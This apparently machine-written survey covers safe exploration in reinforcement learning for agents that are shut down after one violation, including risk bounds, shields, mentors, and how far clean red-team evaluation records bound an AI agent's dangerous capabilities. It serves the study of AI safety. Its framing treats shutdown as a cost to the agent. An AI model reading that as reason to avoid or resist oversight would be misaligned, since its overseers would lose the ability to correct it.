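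Researchers who guarantee safety during learning don't all guarantee the same thing. The strongest kind of guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no violation happens at any point. This caps the ruin probability at δ, so it is already a lifetime limit. More often, researchers guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the agent tries has an expected cost of at most d per episode. If a violation costs 1, the ruin probability over N episodes is then at most

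δ + Nd.

The first term covers the chance that the agent's estimates are badly wrong, and the second covers the risk that the limit allows even when the estimates are right. With δ and d both at 1%, the bound reaches 100% after 99 episodes. To keep the second term to 1% over 1,000 episodes, d must be 1 in 100,000.

### Keeping a way back

In 2012, Moldovan and Abbeel proposed that an agent should explore only states from which it can probably return. They fix a home state and a safety level, such as 0.98. If someone recalls the agent at a random time, a return policy must bring it home with at least that probability. An agent in permanent shutdown can't return, so the definition counts shutdown as a failure without a special rule.

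The agent starts with a prior belief, which assigns probabilities to the ways its environment might work, and updates it after every observation. Finding the best policy that meets the safety level is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient algorithm for the general problem. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can handle quickly. Their algorithm first finds the best policy for getting back from each state. Then, among the outward policies that keep a return likely enough, it finds the one with the most expected reward and new information. It applies a penalty wherever the agent is unsure what an action will do.

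In their grid-world example, each square has a height from 1 to 5. The agent can drop any distance but can climb only one level at a time, and it sees only the heights of neighbouring squares, so a careless step can strand it in a pit. On one map, the way back from the square to the east ran through an unseen square, and one of that square's five possible heights would have blocked it, so moving east was 80% safe. The agent had more to discover in the east, but it stayed away when the safety level was set to 1. It moved east when the level was set lower. On another map, the agent first judged a move unsafe, then explored elsewhere until it had seen enough to know that the move was safe.

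This caution helped the agent explore. On a simulated 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, an ordinary explorer soon got stuck in a crater and reduced the uncertainty in its map, measured as entropy, by 3,214 over 15,000 steps. In the same number of steps, the cautious agent reduced it by 7,680 at a safety level of 0.98 and by 35,975 at 0.70.

However, the safety level applies to each plan, not to the agent's whole lifetime. The algorithm makes a new plan after every step, treating the agent's current position as the new home and restoring the full risk allowance. At a safety level of 0.98, an agent that carried out 35 plans in a row, each using its whole 2%, would more likely than not end up stranded. A single step rarely uses the whole allowance, so the actual risk may be much lower, but the algorithm doesn't guarantee that. The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the prior belief. Having a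 way back protects the agent from traps, but not from a violation that the exploratory action causes directly, as in version A.

### Growing a set of safe policies

An agent can also start from behaviour it knows is safe and extend it in small steps. Suppose a robot arm may press on an object with at most 50 newtons. At a speed of 1 metre per second it presses with 40 newtons, and the designer knows that the force rises by at most 20 newtons for each extra metre per second, so any speed up to 1.5 metres per second is safe. If the arm tries 1.5 and measures 45 newtons, it can then go up to 1.75.

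SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues published in 2015, turned this idea into an algorithm that also allows for noisy measurements. It needs measurements that show how close the agent is to the limit. The arm can learn from forces that come close to the limit without exceeding it, but an agent that observes only whether a violation has happened gets no warning before the violation that shuts it down.

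Early methods of this kind kept exploring until their estimates of the safe region converged. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2020) adds a rule for stopping sooner. The agent keeps a cautious and an optimistic estimate of the safe region. If the best plan under the optimistic estimate still leads to states inside the cautious one, the agent stops testing which states are safe, because expanding the cautious estimate would not increase its reward. This rule suits an agent that is shut down permanently after one violation, since it should avoid even a small risk with nothing to gain.

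*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) reports that SafeOpt's successors worked well on real machines, but only for controllers with few adjustable settings. The paper's own algorithm is meant for more complex policies. It learns a model of how actions change the environment, along with a range of plausible alternatives. It uses only policies that it estimates would stay within the limit even under the worst of these alternatives. At first, it chooses the one with the most uncertain results, since trying that policy provides the most information. After a fixed number of episodes, it switches to pursuing reward.

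The designer must give the agent at least one safe policy to begin with and the cost of every state and action, so that the agent only has to learn how its actions change its state. Similar actions must also have similar results. Safe exploration without any such assumptions is an ill-posed problem, according to As and colleagues.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the guarantee holds in every episode, but it limits only the expected cost per episode, so the probability of ruin over N episodes can be as high as δ + Nd. A d small enough to make long survival likely leaves the agent very little room to explore, because the paper's rule adds a new policy to the safe set only if the worst-case cost of some known policy, plus a measure of how differently the new one behaves, is at most d. If d were zero, the agent could never add a policy that behaves differently, and even at 1 in 100,000 it could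 add only near copies of what it already does.

In simulated tasks with a pendulum and a pole on a cart, the algorithm explored for ten episodes without breaking the constraints, while a version that relied on its average prediction broke them. In tasks where the agent works from camera images, As and colleagues let it collect data for 200,000 steps before requiring it to be safe, because an untrained neural network can't predict what is dangerous. These steps made up less than 5% of all the data and greatly reduced later violations. But an agent that can be shut down permanently would have to complete them without a violation, or take them somewhere harmless.

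### Starting from a safe policy with room to spare

Earlier algorithms for learning in a CMDP typically let the total violation grow with the square root of the number of episodes. In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) reduced it to zero for an agent that starts with a policy whose expected cost is below the limit. The agent can use the slack between that cost and the limit to explore.

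The algorithm follows the known policy until it has enough data to be confident that this policy leaves some slack below the limit. After that, it considers every policy that would meet the limit even if costs were at the high end of its estimates, and picks the one that would earn the most if rewards were also at the high end of its estimates. It has to be more careful when there is less slack, and halving the slack doubles the main term of the regret bound.

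"Zero violation" here means that no policy's expected cost exceeds the limit. An agent can meet this standard in every episode while its cumulative risk of shutdown keeps growing.

The safety margins in the proof are also extremely wide. For a problem with 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps per episode and a slack of 0.5, the paper's formulas at 95% confidence would keep the agent on its known policy for more than 500 million episodes, even if that policy always visited the same states. An agent with 1,000 episodes would never try anything else. The result shows that safe learning is possible in principle, but the method isn't practical for an agent with few episodes.

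Liu and colleagues also consider an agent that knows a safe policy exists but not what it is. Their second algorithm keeps the total excess cost below a constant, no matter how many episodes the agent runs. The agent can still exceed the limit from the first episode, so the algorithm offers little protection against an early shutdown.

Mazumdar and colleagues limit the probability of reaching a forbidden state before the goal, and their method also keeps to this limit during learning, with high confidence. It uses a border zone, called a proxy set, that the agent must pass through before it can enter a forbidden state. The agent can act at random outside the zone without immediate danger, but inside it follows a safe baseline policy, which the paper gives a way to compute.

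If the agent knew the whole border zone and, for every state in it, an action that can't lead to a forbidden state, it could explore the rest of the environment forever with zero probability of ruin. That guarantee would hold under permanent shutdown, but the designer would have to know exactly where the danger begins. Otherwise, the limit still applies only to each episode separately.

According to a lemma in the paper, an agent with a limit on its risk at each moment will still reach an unsafe state with probability 1 if the process has no goal at which to stop. The proof assumes the same positive risk at every step, so the conclusion doesn't hold for risks that shrink fast enough to have a finite sum.

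### Blocking unsafe actions

A shield is a program that checks each action before the agent takes it and substitutes a safe one if necessary. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2015) describes a related method. Before the agent starts, a computer works out a broad set of strategies that meet the safety requirement, and the agent explores only within that set to learn how well each strategy performs. But the designer must already know enough about the dangers to compute the set.

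Checking each action separately is not enough to keep the agent within the limit. Moldovan and Abbeel show that the same action can be part of a safe policy or an unsafe one, depending on how often the agent repeats it. In version B, for example, a shield that allowed any action with a risk of up to 0.1% would let the agent use the new method in all 1,000 episodes.

Feng and colleagues avoid this problem by checking whether the agent could still avoid a violation. Their shield lets the train accelerate only if it could brake in time afterwards. An expert uses software to prove in advance that a train following this rule never overshoots. The braking distance depends on the slope of the track, which is unknown at first. The shield initially assumes the worst possible slope, then becomes less strict as the train measures the track.

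Measurements are noisy, so any new estimate might be wrong. The designer sets a safety budget, such as 0.1%. Each time the shield uses measurements to improve an estimate, there is a small probability ε that the new one is too optimistic, and the shield subtracts ε from the budget. When the budget runs out, the shield stops updating its estimates. Feng and colleagues prove that the agent stays safe for its entire run, however long, with probability at least 1 minus the budget. An agent facing permanent shutdown needs this kind of lifetime limit.

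The margin of error grows slowly as ε shrinks. If the noise follows a normal distribution, averaging n equally noisy measurements leaves a margin proportional to z/√n, where z depends on ε. Reducing ε from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 million widens the margin by only about 82%.

The agent can learn when to use the budget and which measurements to combine, but it must make these choices without seeing the measured values. Otherwise it could keep the favourable measurements and discard the rest. The shield hides the values from the agent and never uses the same measurement in two rounds of updates.

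The table shows average results over three training runs per task. The fixed shield never improves its estimates.

| Task | Safety budget | Crashes in training, no shield | Crashes in training, adaptive shield | Test reward, no shield | Test reward, adaptive shield | Test reward, fixed shield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Train on one route | 0.1% for all of training | 111 | 0 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
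| Train on irregular tracks, precise sensors | 1 in 10 million per episode | 103 | 0 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Train on regular tracks, noisy sensors | 1 in 10 million per episode | 94 | 0 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Robot crossing a river at night | 1 in 10 million per episode | 326 | 0 | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 1 in 10 million per episode | 987 | 0 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 |

The adaptive shield recovered most of the reward that the fixed one gave up. In the river task, where the robot had to find a bridge in the dark, it learned to gather information before taking the dangerous step. It approached the river, switched on its lamp and followed the bank until it saw the bridge.

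No shielded agent crashed under either budget, so the results don't show how the risk changes with the budget. They also can't confirm the 0.1% figure, which comes from the proof. Three runs on the single route would probably all avoid a crash even if each had a 10% risk of one.

The per-episode budget resets each episode, and Feng and colleagues multiply it by the number of episodes to get a limit for all of training. The aircraft trained for at least 10,000 episodes, so its total limit is at least 0.1%. A designer who wants a lifetime limit has to fix the number of episodes in advance or use a single budget for all of them.

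The proof assumes that the equations describe the train correctly, that the noise has the stated distribution and that a safe fallback always exists. A train can fall back on braking, but many agents have no equivalent and so can't use this kind of shield.

*Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani, 2026) requires less knowledge of the environment. The agent learns a barrier function, which gives every state a number that is low for starting states and high for unsafe ones. This number must fall on average at each step. If it is never negative, is at most 0.01 at the start and is at least 1 in every unsafe state, the agent has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching an unsafe state, by the same reasoning as for Lundberg's bound on an insurer's ruin.

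A correct barrier would therefore give a lifetime limit. But the agent learns the barrier while it explores, and the guarantee improves with more exploration, so it is weakest at the start, when an agent that is permanently shut down after one violation most needs it.

### Limiting the number of violations

Bharadhwaj and colleagues study an agent with even less information. It has no safe policy and no model of the environment, only a signal when it fails. It trains a safety critic, a neural network that estimates how likely an action is to lead to failure, and biases it towards overestimating the danger. Before acting, the agent uses the critic to evaluate its intended action. If the estimate is too high, it draws another action, up to 100 times. If none passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimate, so it may act even when every action it drew looks dangerous.

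Bharadhwaj and colleagues also limit how much the policy can change in each update, which lets them bound the failure probability of every new policy. One term in the bound contains the factor γ/(1 − γ)², which is 9,900 at γ = 0.99, so the bound can easily exceed 100% unless the updates are very small.

If the failure cap shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, the total number of failures in T steps grows at most in proportion to √T, so an agent that trains four times as long may fail twice as many times. A bound on the number of violations rules out the first violation only if the bound is below 1. An agent that failed once, in its first episode, would comfortably satisfy the √T bound.

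In simulated robot tasks, the method reduced the failure rate by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. Agents still failed quite often at first, even when the researchers set the permitted failure probability to zero, because the critic had not yet learned to recognise danger. The failure rate took about 500 episodes to drop below the specified threshold, and an agent that is permanently shut down after one violation could be shut down before then.

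### Finding unsafe actions by trying them

Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that their agent can't avoid failure altogether, because it has to fail a few times to learn what failure is. Attempts to rule out violations with certainty have the same problem. Castellano and colleagues' method for finding safe actions depends only on which outcomes are possible, but an agent that doesn't know this has to find out by trial.

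Suppose an agent stops using an action once that action has caused a violation. If five actions are unsafe, it needs five violations to eliminate them all. If each causes a violation one time in ten, the agent has to take unsafe actions about 50 times. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) is an example of research on limiting how often this happens. Under permanent shutdown, the agent would be stopped at the first violation, before it could eliminate the other four actions.

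### What the agent has to know beforehand

An agent has no data at its first step, so a guarantee that holds from that step has to rest on knowledge the designer supplies, and it fails if that knowledge is wrong. Moldovan and Abbeel use a prior belief about the terrain. Liu et al. and As et al. use a policy that is already safe. Feng et al. use equations of motion and a brake, and theirs is the only one of these guarantees that directly caps the probability of ruin. Bharadhwaj et al. require the least prior knowledge, but their guarantee is the least useful for an agent that is permanently shut down after one violation.

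None of these methods can make the trial in version A safer, because the agent switches from a known method to an unknown one in a single step and gets no warning before a violation. Whether a lifetime limit permits the trial therefore depends on what the designer already knows about p. These methods become useful if the designer can divide the switch into smaller steps, for example by running the new method slowly at first, with a sensor that shows how close the agent has come to breaking the rule.

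## How can an agent learn about a danger it can meet only once?

In the "Heaven or Hell" problem, an agent must choose between two actions without knowing which is good and which is bad. Suppose the bad one triggers permanent shutdown. If the agent picks the left action with probability x, its chance of shutdown is x if the left action is bad and 1 − x if the right one is. At least one of these is 50% or more, so no rule for choosing can guarantee better than even odds of avoiding shutdown. The agent can't use trial and error either, because if its first choice is wrong, it is shut down before it can apply what it learned.

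An agent with a known safe method, as in the worked case, doesn't have to guess, but it must still decide what to do about the untried action. Plaut and colleagues point out that ignoring the action could mean missing a large benefit, while trying it could be disastrous. Researchers in the earlier work they survey avoid this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from every error, by giving it prior knowledge, or by letting it ask for help. Without any of these, the agent can learn only from its own record of survival and any warnings it gets along the way.

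### Why a thorough explorer doesn't last

Theorists often ask whether a learning agent eventually does as well as possible. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent guaranteed to do so in every environment they consider will not last in a dangerous one. They consider all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The agent's value at any moment is its expected discounted reward from then on, scaled so that earning 1 at every future step gives a value of 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, the gap between its value and the best possible value from its current position shrinks to zero with probability 1. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the average of this gap over time shrink to zero.

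The theorem also assumes that nothing the agent can do in the actual environment brings its value towards 1. This assumption, called No Heaven, allows the agent to earn the maximum reward infinitely often, but not almost all the time forever. If the agent knew that it had reached a heaven, where its value does approach 1, it could stop exploring.

The proof first shows that the agent must try everything. Suppose it has pressed a button nine times and never presses it again, although it passes the button infinitely often. Imagine a second environment that is identical except that the tenth press brings maximum reward forever. The agent never makes that press, so it has the same experiences and behaves the same way in both environments. Each time it passes the button in the second environment, the best possible value is 1, but the agent's value stays below 1 because of No Heaven. The agent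 is therefore not asymptotically optimal. To be asymptotically optimal, it has to press the button a tenth time, then an eleventh, and so on forever. The same argument applies to any plan that a program could specify.

Now suppose one of these plans would destroy the agent with probability at least ε whenever it is in some recognisable situation that keeps recurring. The agent carries out the plan infinitely often, and its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)^n, which shrinks to zero as n grows. With probability 1, then, either something destroys the agent or, from some point on, it never again has a recognisable opportunity to be destroyed. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, since a capable agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power before it could no longer destroy itself. Almost the same result holds for a weakly optimal agent, but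 the opportunities must make up a lasting share of its time.

The result covers any event, including a violation that triggers shutdown. The alternative to shutdown can be harmless. For example, a train whose brakes make overshooting physically impossible has lost nothing of value. The theorem has no time limit, so it doesn't rule out a good chance of surviving 1,000 episodes. It also depends on the agent treating every computable environment as possible. An agent that already knew there was no heaven on the tenth press would have no reason to press the button again.

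### Why a trapped agent counts as optimal, and what it costs to stop

Asymptotic optimality has the same flaw as regret measured from the agent's current position. An agent that is shut down in its first episode meets the standard, because no policy could do better after the shutdown. Regret measured from the beginning of the run is a stricter standard, and Cohen and colleagues note that agents designed to meet it were already known to fall into traps. Their result shows that agents designed for asymptotic optimality, the weaker standard, fall into them too.

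Giving up the standard means the agent may miss something good and never find out. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that this time never comes. At the start, there is a 25% chance that the second action already gives 1. Trying it once is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent should explore.

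Suppose the agent tries the second action again at step 100 and gets no reward. The probability that the action will ever give a reward is now 1 in 103, and another attempt is worth at most about 0.455, so the agent should stop exploring permanently. If the action starts giving rewards at step 200, the agent will get half the reward it could from then on.

This agent gives up only a little reward by exploring, but it still does better to stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues consider stopping reasonable. As a child, one of them wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but he never tried it, although it bothered him that he might be missing out. They propose an alternative agent, Mentee, which leaves its exploration to a mentor.

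### Acting or abstaining

Liaw and Plaut study an agent that has no mentor but can always abstain. In each round it sees a new situation, described by n numbers, and either abstains, which earns zero, or commits, which means following a policy it already has. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy works well at the origin, which represents a familiar situation, and a situation's distance from the origin measures how unfamiliar it is. The reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance, so similar situations have similar rewards. When the agent abstains, it doesn't learn what would have happened if it had committed.

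Some caution is provably necessary. Suppose the reward for committing is 1 − L × distance, and very unfamiliar situations are common enough that the average distance is infinite. An agent that always commits in the first round has a regret of at least L × distance − 1 in that round, so its average regret is infinite. Standard bandit algorithms make this mistake because they begin by trying every option.

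They also prove that caution isn't always enough. Suppose that in a run of T rounds, every situation is at distance T. Committing either earns 1 every time or loses LT − 1 every time, with equal probability, and the agent can find out which only by committing. If it ever commits, its first attempt adds (LT − 1)/2 to its expected regret. If it never does, its expected regret is T/2. Expected regret therefore grows in proportion to T whatever the agent does. With L = 1 and 1,000 rounds, it is about 500 either way.

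An agent can take a middle course by exploring only where it can recover from mistakes. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm draws a trusted region around the origin with a radius of ln T, which is about 13 for 500,000 rounds, and always abstains outside it. Inside, the algorithm divides the space into small cubes with sides of T^(−1/(n+2)) and keeps an average of the rewards from each cube. It commits in a cube until even an optimistic estimate of the reward there is negative, then abstains there permanently. If L is 1, a mistake inside the region loses at most about 13 in reward, which the agent can make up later.

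Up to a constant factor, the expected regret is at most

(L + σ²) T^((n+1)/(n+2)) (ln T)^(n+1) + T × P(distance ≥ ln T),

where σ² measures the noise in the rewards. The second term is the reward the agent may miss by abstaining outside the trusted region. For any fixed distribution of situations, the whole bound grows more slowly than T, so average regret per round approaches zero.

The bound worsens quickly as the number of dimensions rises. Ignoring logarithms and constants, the bound on regret over a million rounds is about 10,000 in one dimension, 316,000 in ten and 873,000 in a hundred. If the constants are 1, including the logarithms raises the one-dimensional figure to about 1.9 million, whereas an agent that always abstained could lose at most a million. The theorem is therefore informative only for very long runs in simple settings.

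The cautious algorithm did better in simulations than this suggests. Liaw and Plaut tested it in one dimension for up to 500,000 rounds, with ten runs per setting. When committing always paid 1, both it and an ordinary exploring algorithm did well. When committing paid 1 minus the distance, the ordinary algorithm still did well as long as very unfamiliar situations were rare. When they were common, it did terribly, while the cautious algorithm learned where to commit. Liaw and Plaut describe these tests as basic illustrations, not rigorous validation.

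A catastrophe in this model is a very large loss, after which the agent carries on. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that a long enough run can make up for any single loss, so no error in the model is irreparable in every case. As an alternative, they suggest inescapable states. Permanent shutdown is one such state, and the loss from it grows with the length of the run. In the hardest simulation, the trusted region contains about 1,900 cubes in which committing does harm, and the agent gives up on a cube only after committing there at least once. If each of these mistakes triggered permanent shutdown, the first would end the run.

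### What does a clean record show?

An agent that has survived n episodes has at least some evidence about its risk. Suppose the probability of a violation, p, is the same in every episode, and the agent initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The chance of n clean episodes is (1 − p)^n, which averages 1/(n + 1) over these values. After n clean episodes, the chance of surviving m more is therefore

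(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

After n episodes without a violation, the chance of a violation in the next episode (m = 1) is therefore 1/(n + 2). The chance of surviving another n episodes (m = n) is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which falls toward one half as n grows.

An agent can also bound p without a prior belief. After n clean episodes, p is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because if p were higher, the chance of n clean episodes would be less than about e^(−3), or 5%.

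| Clean episodes | Chance of a violation in the next | Upper limit on p (95% confidence) | Chance of surviving another 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1.0% | 3% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.03% | 91% |
| 100,000 | 0.001% | 0.003% | 99% |

After 1,000 clean episodes, the next one looks quite safe, but the chance of shutdown per episode could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, the agent has a 95% chance of being shut down within the next 1,000 episodes. To be confident of surviving a large number of future episodes, the agent needs a clean record of many more episodes than that.

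These figures depend heavily on what the agent believed before it started. An agent that considers all values of p equally likely gives no weight to the possibility that p is exactly zero. If an agent starts with a 50% chance that the method is perfectly safe and spreads the other 50% evenly over all values of p, then after 1,000 clean episodes its chance of surviving another 1,000 is about 99.95%, compared with 50% for the first agent.

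How long a record should be also depends on how bad a mistake would be. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends that if deploying an unsafe AI model would be L times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the developer should deploy only once the odds that the model is unsafe have fallen to 1 in L. If the odds start even and L is 100, the developer needs, by the paper's calculation, at least 915 clean tests for a harm rate of 1% and 92,097 for a rate of 0.01%.

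Engineers faced this problem long before they had learning agents. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a common requirement that civil aircraft have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this from failure-free operation alone would take about 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years. The requirement isn't excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft at that failure rate would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

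Engineers can usually learn from failures too, by fixing each fault as it appears, but the returns diminish. After 40 failures in one command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving those that rarely cause failures. An agent that shuts down at its first violation can't make even the early, easy corrections.

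Littlewood and Strigini add that every fix may introduce a new fault, so engineers can trust the fix only after the software has run for a long time without failing. A learning agent keeps changing its own policy, so the older part of its record may describe behaviour it no longer shows. The record also covers only what the agent has done. In version A, 1,000 clean episodes with the known method provide no evidence about the new one. The agent would need 59 clean trials of the new method to be 95% confident that the risk per trial is at most 5%, but it can run only one.

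### Every survivor has a clean record

The first violation ends the run, so any agent still running has had no violations, however dangerous its method is. If it estimates its risk as the share of its past episodes that contained a violation, the estimate is always zero.

The 3/n rule can also give survivors a limit that is too low. Suppose 1,000 agents each face a 1% risk of shutdown per episode. After 500 episodes, about seven are left, and each calculates an upper limit of 3/500, or 0.6%, which is below the true risk. This is consistent with the rule, which should give a wrong limit to at most about 5% of the agents that start, but the 0.7% who get one here are the only agents still able to use it.

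An agent with a correct prior belief doesn't have this problem. Suppose half of the 1,000 agents have a 1% risk per episode, the other half have none, and every agent knows these proportions. After 500 episodes, all 500 safe agents and about three dangerous ones remain. Each survivor calculates that it has about a 0.65% chance of being dangerous, which matches the actual share of dangerous agents among the survivors. The calculation already accounts for survival, so the agent shouldn't correct for it again. If all 1,000 agents were dangerous but still believed that half were safe, the roughly seven survivors would do the same calculation and be badly wrong, as AIXI can be about a fatal risk that it keeps surviving.

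A designer can introduce another bias by choosing which record to look at. If 1,000 agents use the same method, each with a 1% risk of shutdown per episode, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one survives 500 episodes. Finding one such survivor is almost no evidence that the method is safe. To judge the method's safety from its survivors, the designer has to know how many agents started.

### What near misses add

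If an agent has never committed a violation, its record shows the same result for every episode. It can learn more about the danger if some episodes come close to a violation and it can detect when they do.

Suppose a delivery robot sometimes has to brake hard for a pedestrian, and a violation happens only if the brake then fails. The chance p of a violation in an episode is ab, where a is the chance of an emergency stop and b is the chance that the brake fails when the robot needs it. In 1,000 episodes without a violation, the robot makes 40 emergency stops, so it can estimate a at 4%. Since the brake worked all 40 times, b is below about 3/40, or 7.5%. Multiplying the two puts p below about 0.3%, the same bound the 3/n rule gives without counting the emergency stops.

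Near misses improve the estimate only if the robot has separate information about b. If workshop tests show that the brake fails one time in 1,000, the estimate of p falls to 0.004%. The robot can also use near misses to compare methods, which takes far less time than relying on a clean record. If driving more slowly reduces emergency stops from 40 to 10 per 1,000 episodes, its risk has probably fallen by about three quarters, provided the brake is as reliable as before.

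Some agents can learn from violations they nearly commit. For example, when a shield blocks an action, the agent learns something about its own errors. This works only if the shutdown rule applies to completed actions, not attempts.

An agent can learn more from a graded measurement than from a count of near misses. Suppose a robot arm must stay below 50 newtons, and its peak force per episode averages 40 newtons over 100 episodes, with a standard deviation of 2. From the absence of violations alone, we can conclude only that the chance of exceeding the limit is probably below 3% per episode. But the limit is five standard deviations above the average, so if the peak forces follow a normal distribution, the chance is about 1 in 3.5 million per episode.

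That conclusion depends on the shape of the distribution far beyond anything the arm has measured. A distribution with the same average and spread but fatter tails (Student's t with three degrees of freedom) gives a chance of about 1 in 600, and a hundred measurements may not be enough to tell the two apart. A known limit on how fast the force rises with speed, as in the earlier robot-arm example, is more reliable than an assumed distribution. Liaw and Plaut's limit L is the same sort of assumption as that known limit.

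No such limit holds for many software agents. Littlewood and Strigini explain that software failures come from specific, non-obvious combinations of events rather than from too much of some identifiable stress. A program that handles a million inputs correctly may fail on the next without warning, unlike a train that gradually approaches the end of the platform. An agent that deletes the wrong files because it misread an instruction may have had no near miss beforehand.

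### Testing a danger in stages

If a violation requires several things to go wrong in order, a designer can test each stage separately. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out how much such tests can show about whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task with several milestones. The evaluator starts the agent from a prepared state before each milestone and records whether it gets past. A "clean sheet" is a record in which it never does. The same mathematics applies to a violation that happens only after several safeguards fail in sequence.

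Testing in stages can make a small number of tests far more informative. If an agent never completes a task in forty tests, its chance of completing it is at most about 8.8% per run, at 97.5% confidence. If it instead fails all ten tests at each of four milestones, the upper bound falls to about 0.006%, because the agent would have to pass all four and the probabilities multiply.

The risk over a long deployment depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. Suppose a task has k milestones and the agent makes B attempts, each at a single milestone, with chance p of passing. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, its chance of completing the task is approximately Bp^k when this is small. If it keeps its progress, the chance is approximately (Bp)^k/k!. With four milestones, doubling the number of attempts doubles the risk of completion if the agent starts over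 after each failure, and multiplies it by 16 if the agent keeps its progress.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply this to an evaluation published in 2024 by Phuong and colleagues. In it, two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models, now long outdated, failed all ten unguided runs at each of four milestones. If the risk of completion must be at most 1%, these results cover 185 attempts when each failure erases all progress, but only ten when the agent keeps its progress. To keep the risk to at most 0.01% over a million attempts, an evaluator would need about 1,200 clean tests in the first case and 16 million in the second. A designer who wants long-lasting safeguards should therefore restore all of them whenever one fails.

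These limits hold only if the agent's chance of passing a milestone is never higher than in the tests, whatever has happened so far, and the tests don't check this. Suppose a hidden factor, present in 10% of runs, lets the agent pass both of two milestones. Separate tests would show a 10% chance at each, and multiplying these gives a 1% chance of passing both, but the actual chance is 10%. Safeguards can share a weakness in the same way. An agent that has misunderstood the rule might get past every check that relies on the same misunderstanding, and ten tests of each check could easily all come back clean.

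## Can a mentor, a simulator or other copies take the risk instead?

An agent that can't safely test whether an action is fatal may be able to find out by watching someone who already knows, practising in a simulation, or learning from a copy of itself that tried the action first. This doesn't always remove the risk, so a designer has to check who or what bears it instead.

### Handing exploration to a mentor

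In the "Heaven or Hell" problem, the agent needs only a reliable mentor. If a mentor who never takes a fatal action goes left, the agent knows that left is safe.

In Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the agent can act at each step or delegate the step to an advisor and observe what the advisor does. In every state, the advisor must avoid actions that destroy long-term value and must have at least a small probability, ε, of taking the best action. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, a forerunner of the paper, describes a stricter earlier version in which the best action had to be the advisor's most likely choice.

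Kosoy's agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about how the environment works and how the advisor behaves. At regular intervals, it draws one at random according to its current beliefs and follows the plan that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it delegates to the advisor if any hypothesis still on the list implies that the advisor would never take that action in that situation. The agent drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η, so that a very unlikely hypothesis can't make it delegate forever.

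As long as the true hypothesis stays on the list, the agent never enters a trap. With N equally likely hypotheses, the chance of ever dropping the true one is at most η(N − 1). For ten hypotheses and η = 0.1%, the chance is at most 0.9% over the agent's whole life. A smaller η makes the agent safer, but the bound on the expected number of delegations grows in proportion to 1/η.

With the settings Kosoy recommends, an agent that plans 16 times as far ahead delegates about twice as often in total, and its average regret per step halves. But these bounds are informative only over very long periods. With ten hypotheses, four actions, ε = 0.1 and mild assumptions about the other parameters, the regret bound is uninformative for an agent that plans fewer than about 64 million steps ahead, even if an unspecified constant in the formula is only 1.

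Cohen and colleagues drop the short list of hypotheses. Their agent, Mentee, considers every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, which makes it an idealised design that a real program can only approximate. It defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more. For each number of steps m, it calculates how much its beliefs would change, on average, if the mentor acted for m steps. Its probability of deferring is

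Σ_m 1/(m(m + 1)) × average over k of min{1, cG(m, k)/m},

where k runs from 0 to m − 1, c is a constant that the designer sets, and G(m, k) is the information that the agent expected, k steps ago, to gain from m steps of mentoring. Counting recent expectations as well as current ones makes it likely enough that the mentor stays in control for m steps in a row, which some lessons require.

Information gain falls as the agent learns. For an event with an unknown probability, the first observation yields about 0.28 bits, and one made after 100 others yields about 0.007. Mentee's initial uncertainty is finite, so it can only learn a finite amount, and Cohen and colleagues prove that its probability of deferring to the mentor shrinks to zero. They also prove that Mentee's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. Once Mentee has nothing more to learn from watching the mentor, it can accurately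 predict what the mentor's policy would earn, and it would notice if its own plan were earning less.

In experiments, an approximation of Mentee explored a 10 by 10 grid with walls, traps and dispensers that often gave a reward of 1. An agent that entered a trap lost 30 reward per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee handed about 6.7% of its steps to the mentor and received more reward on average than the mentor did. It also beat three agents that explore thoroughly enough to be asymptotically optimal, because they kept exploring until they fell into traps.

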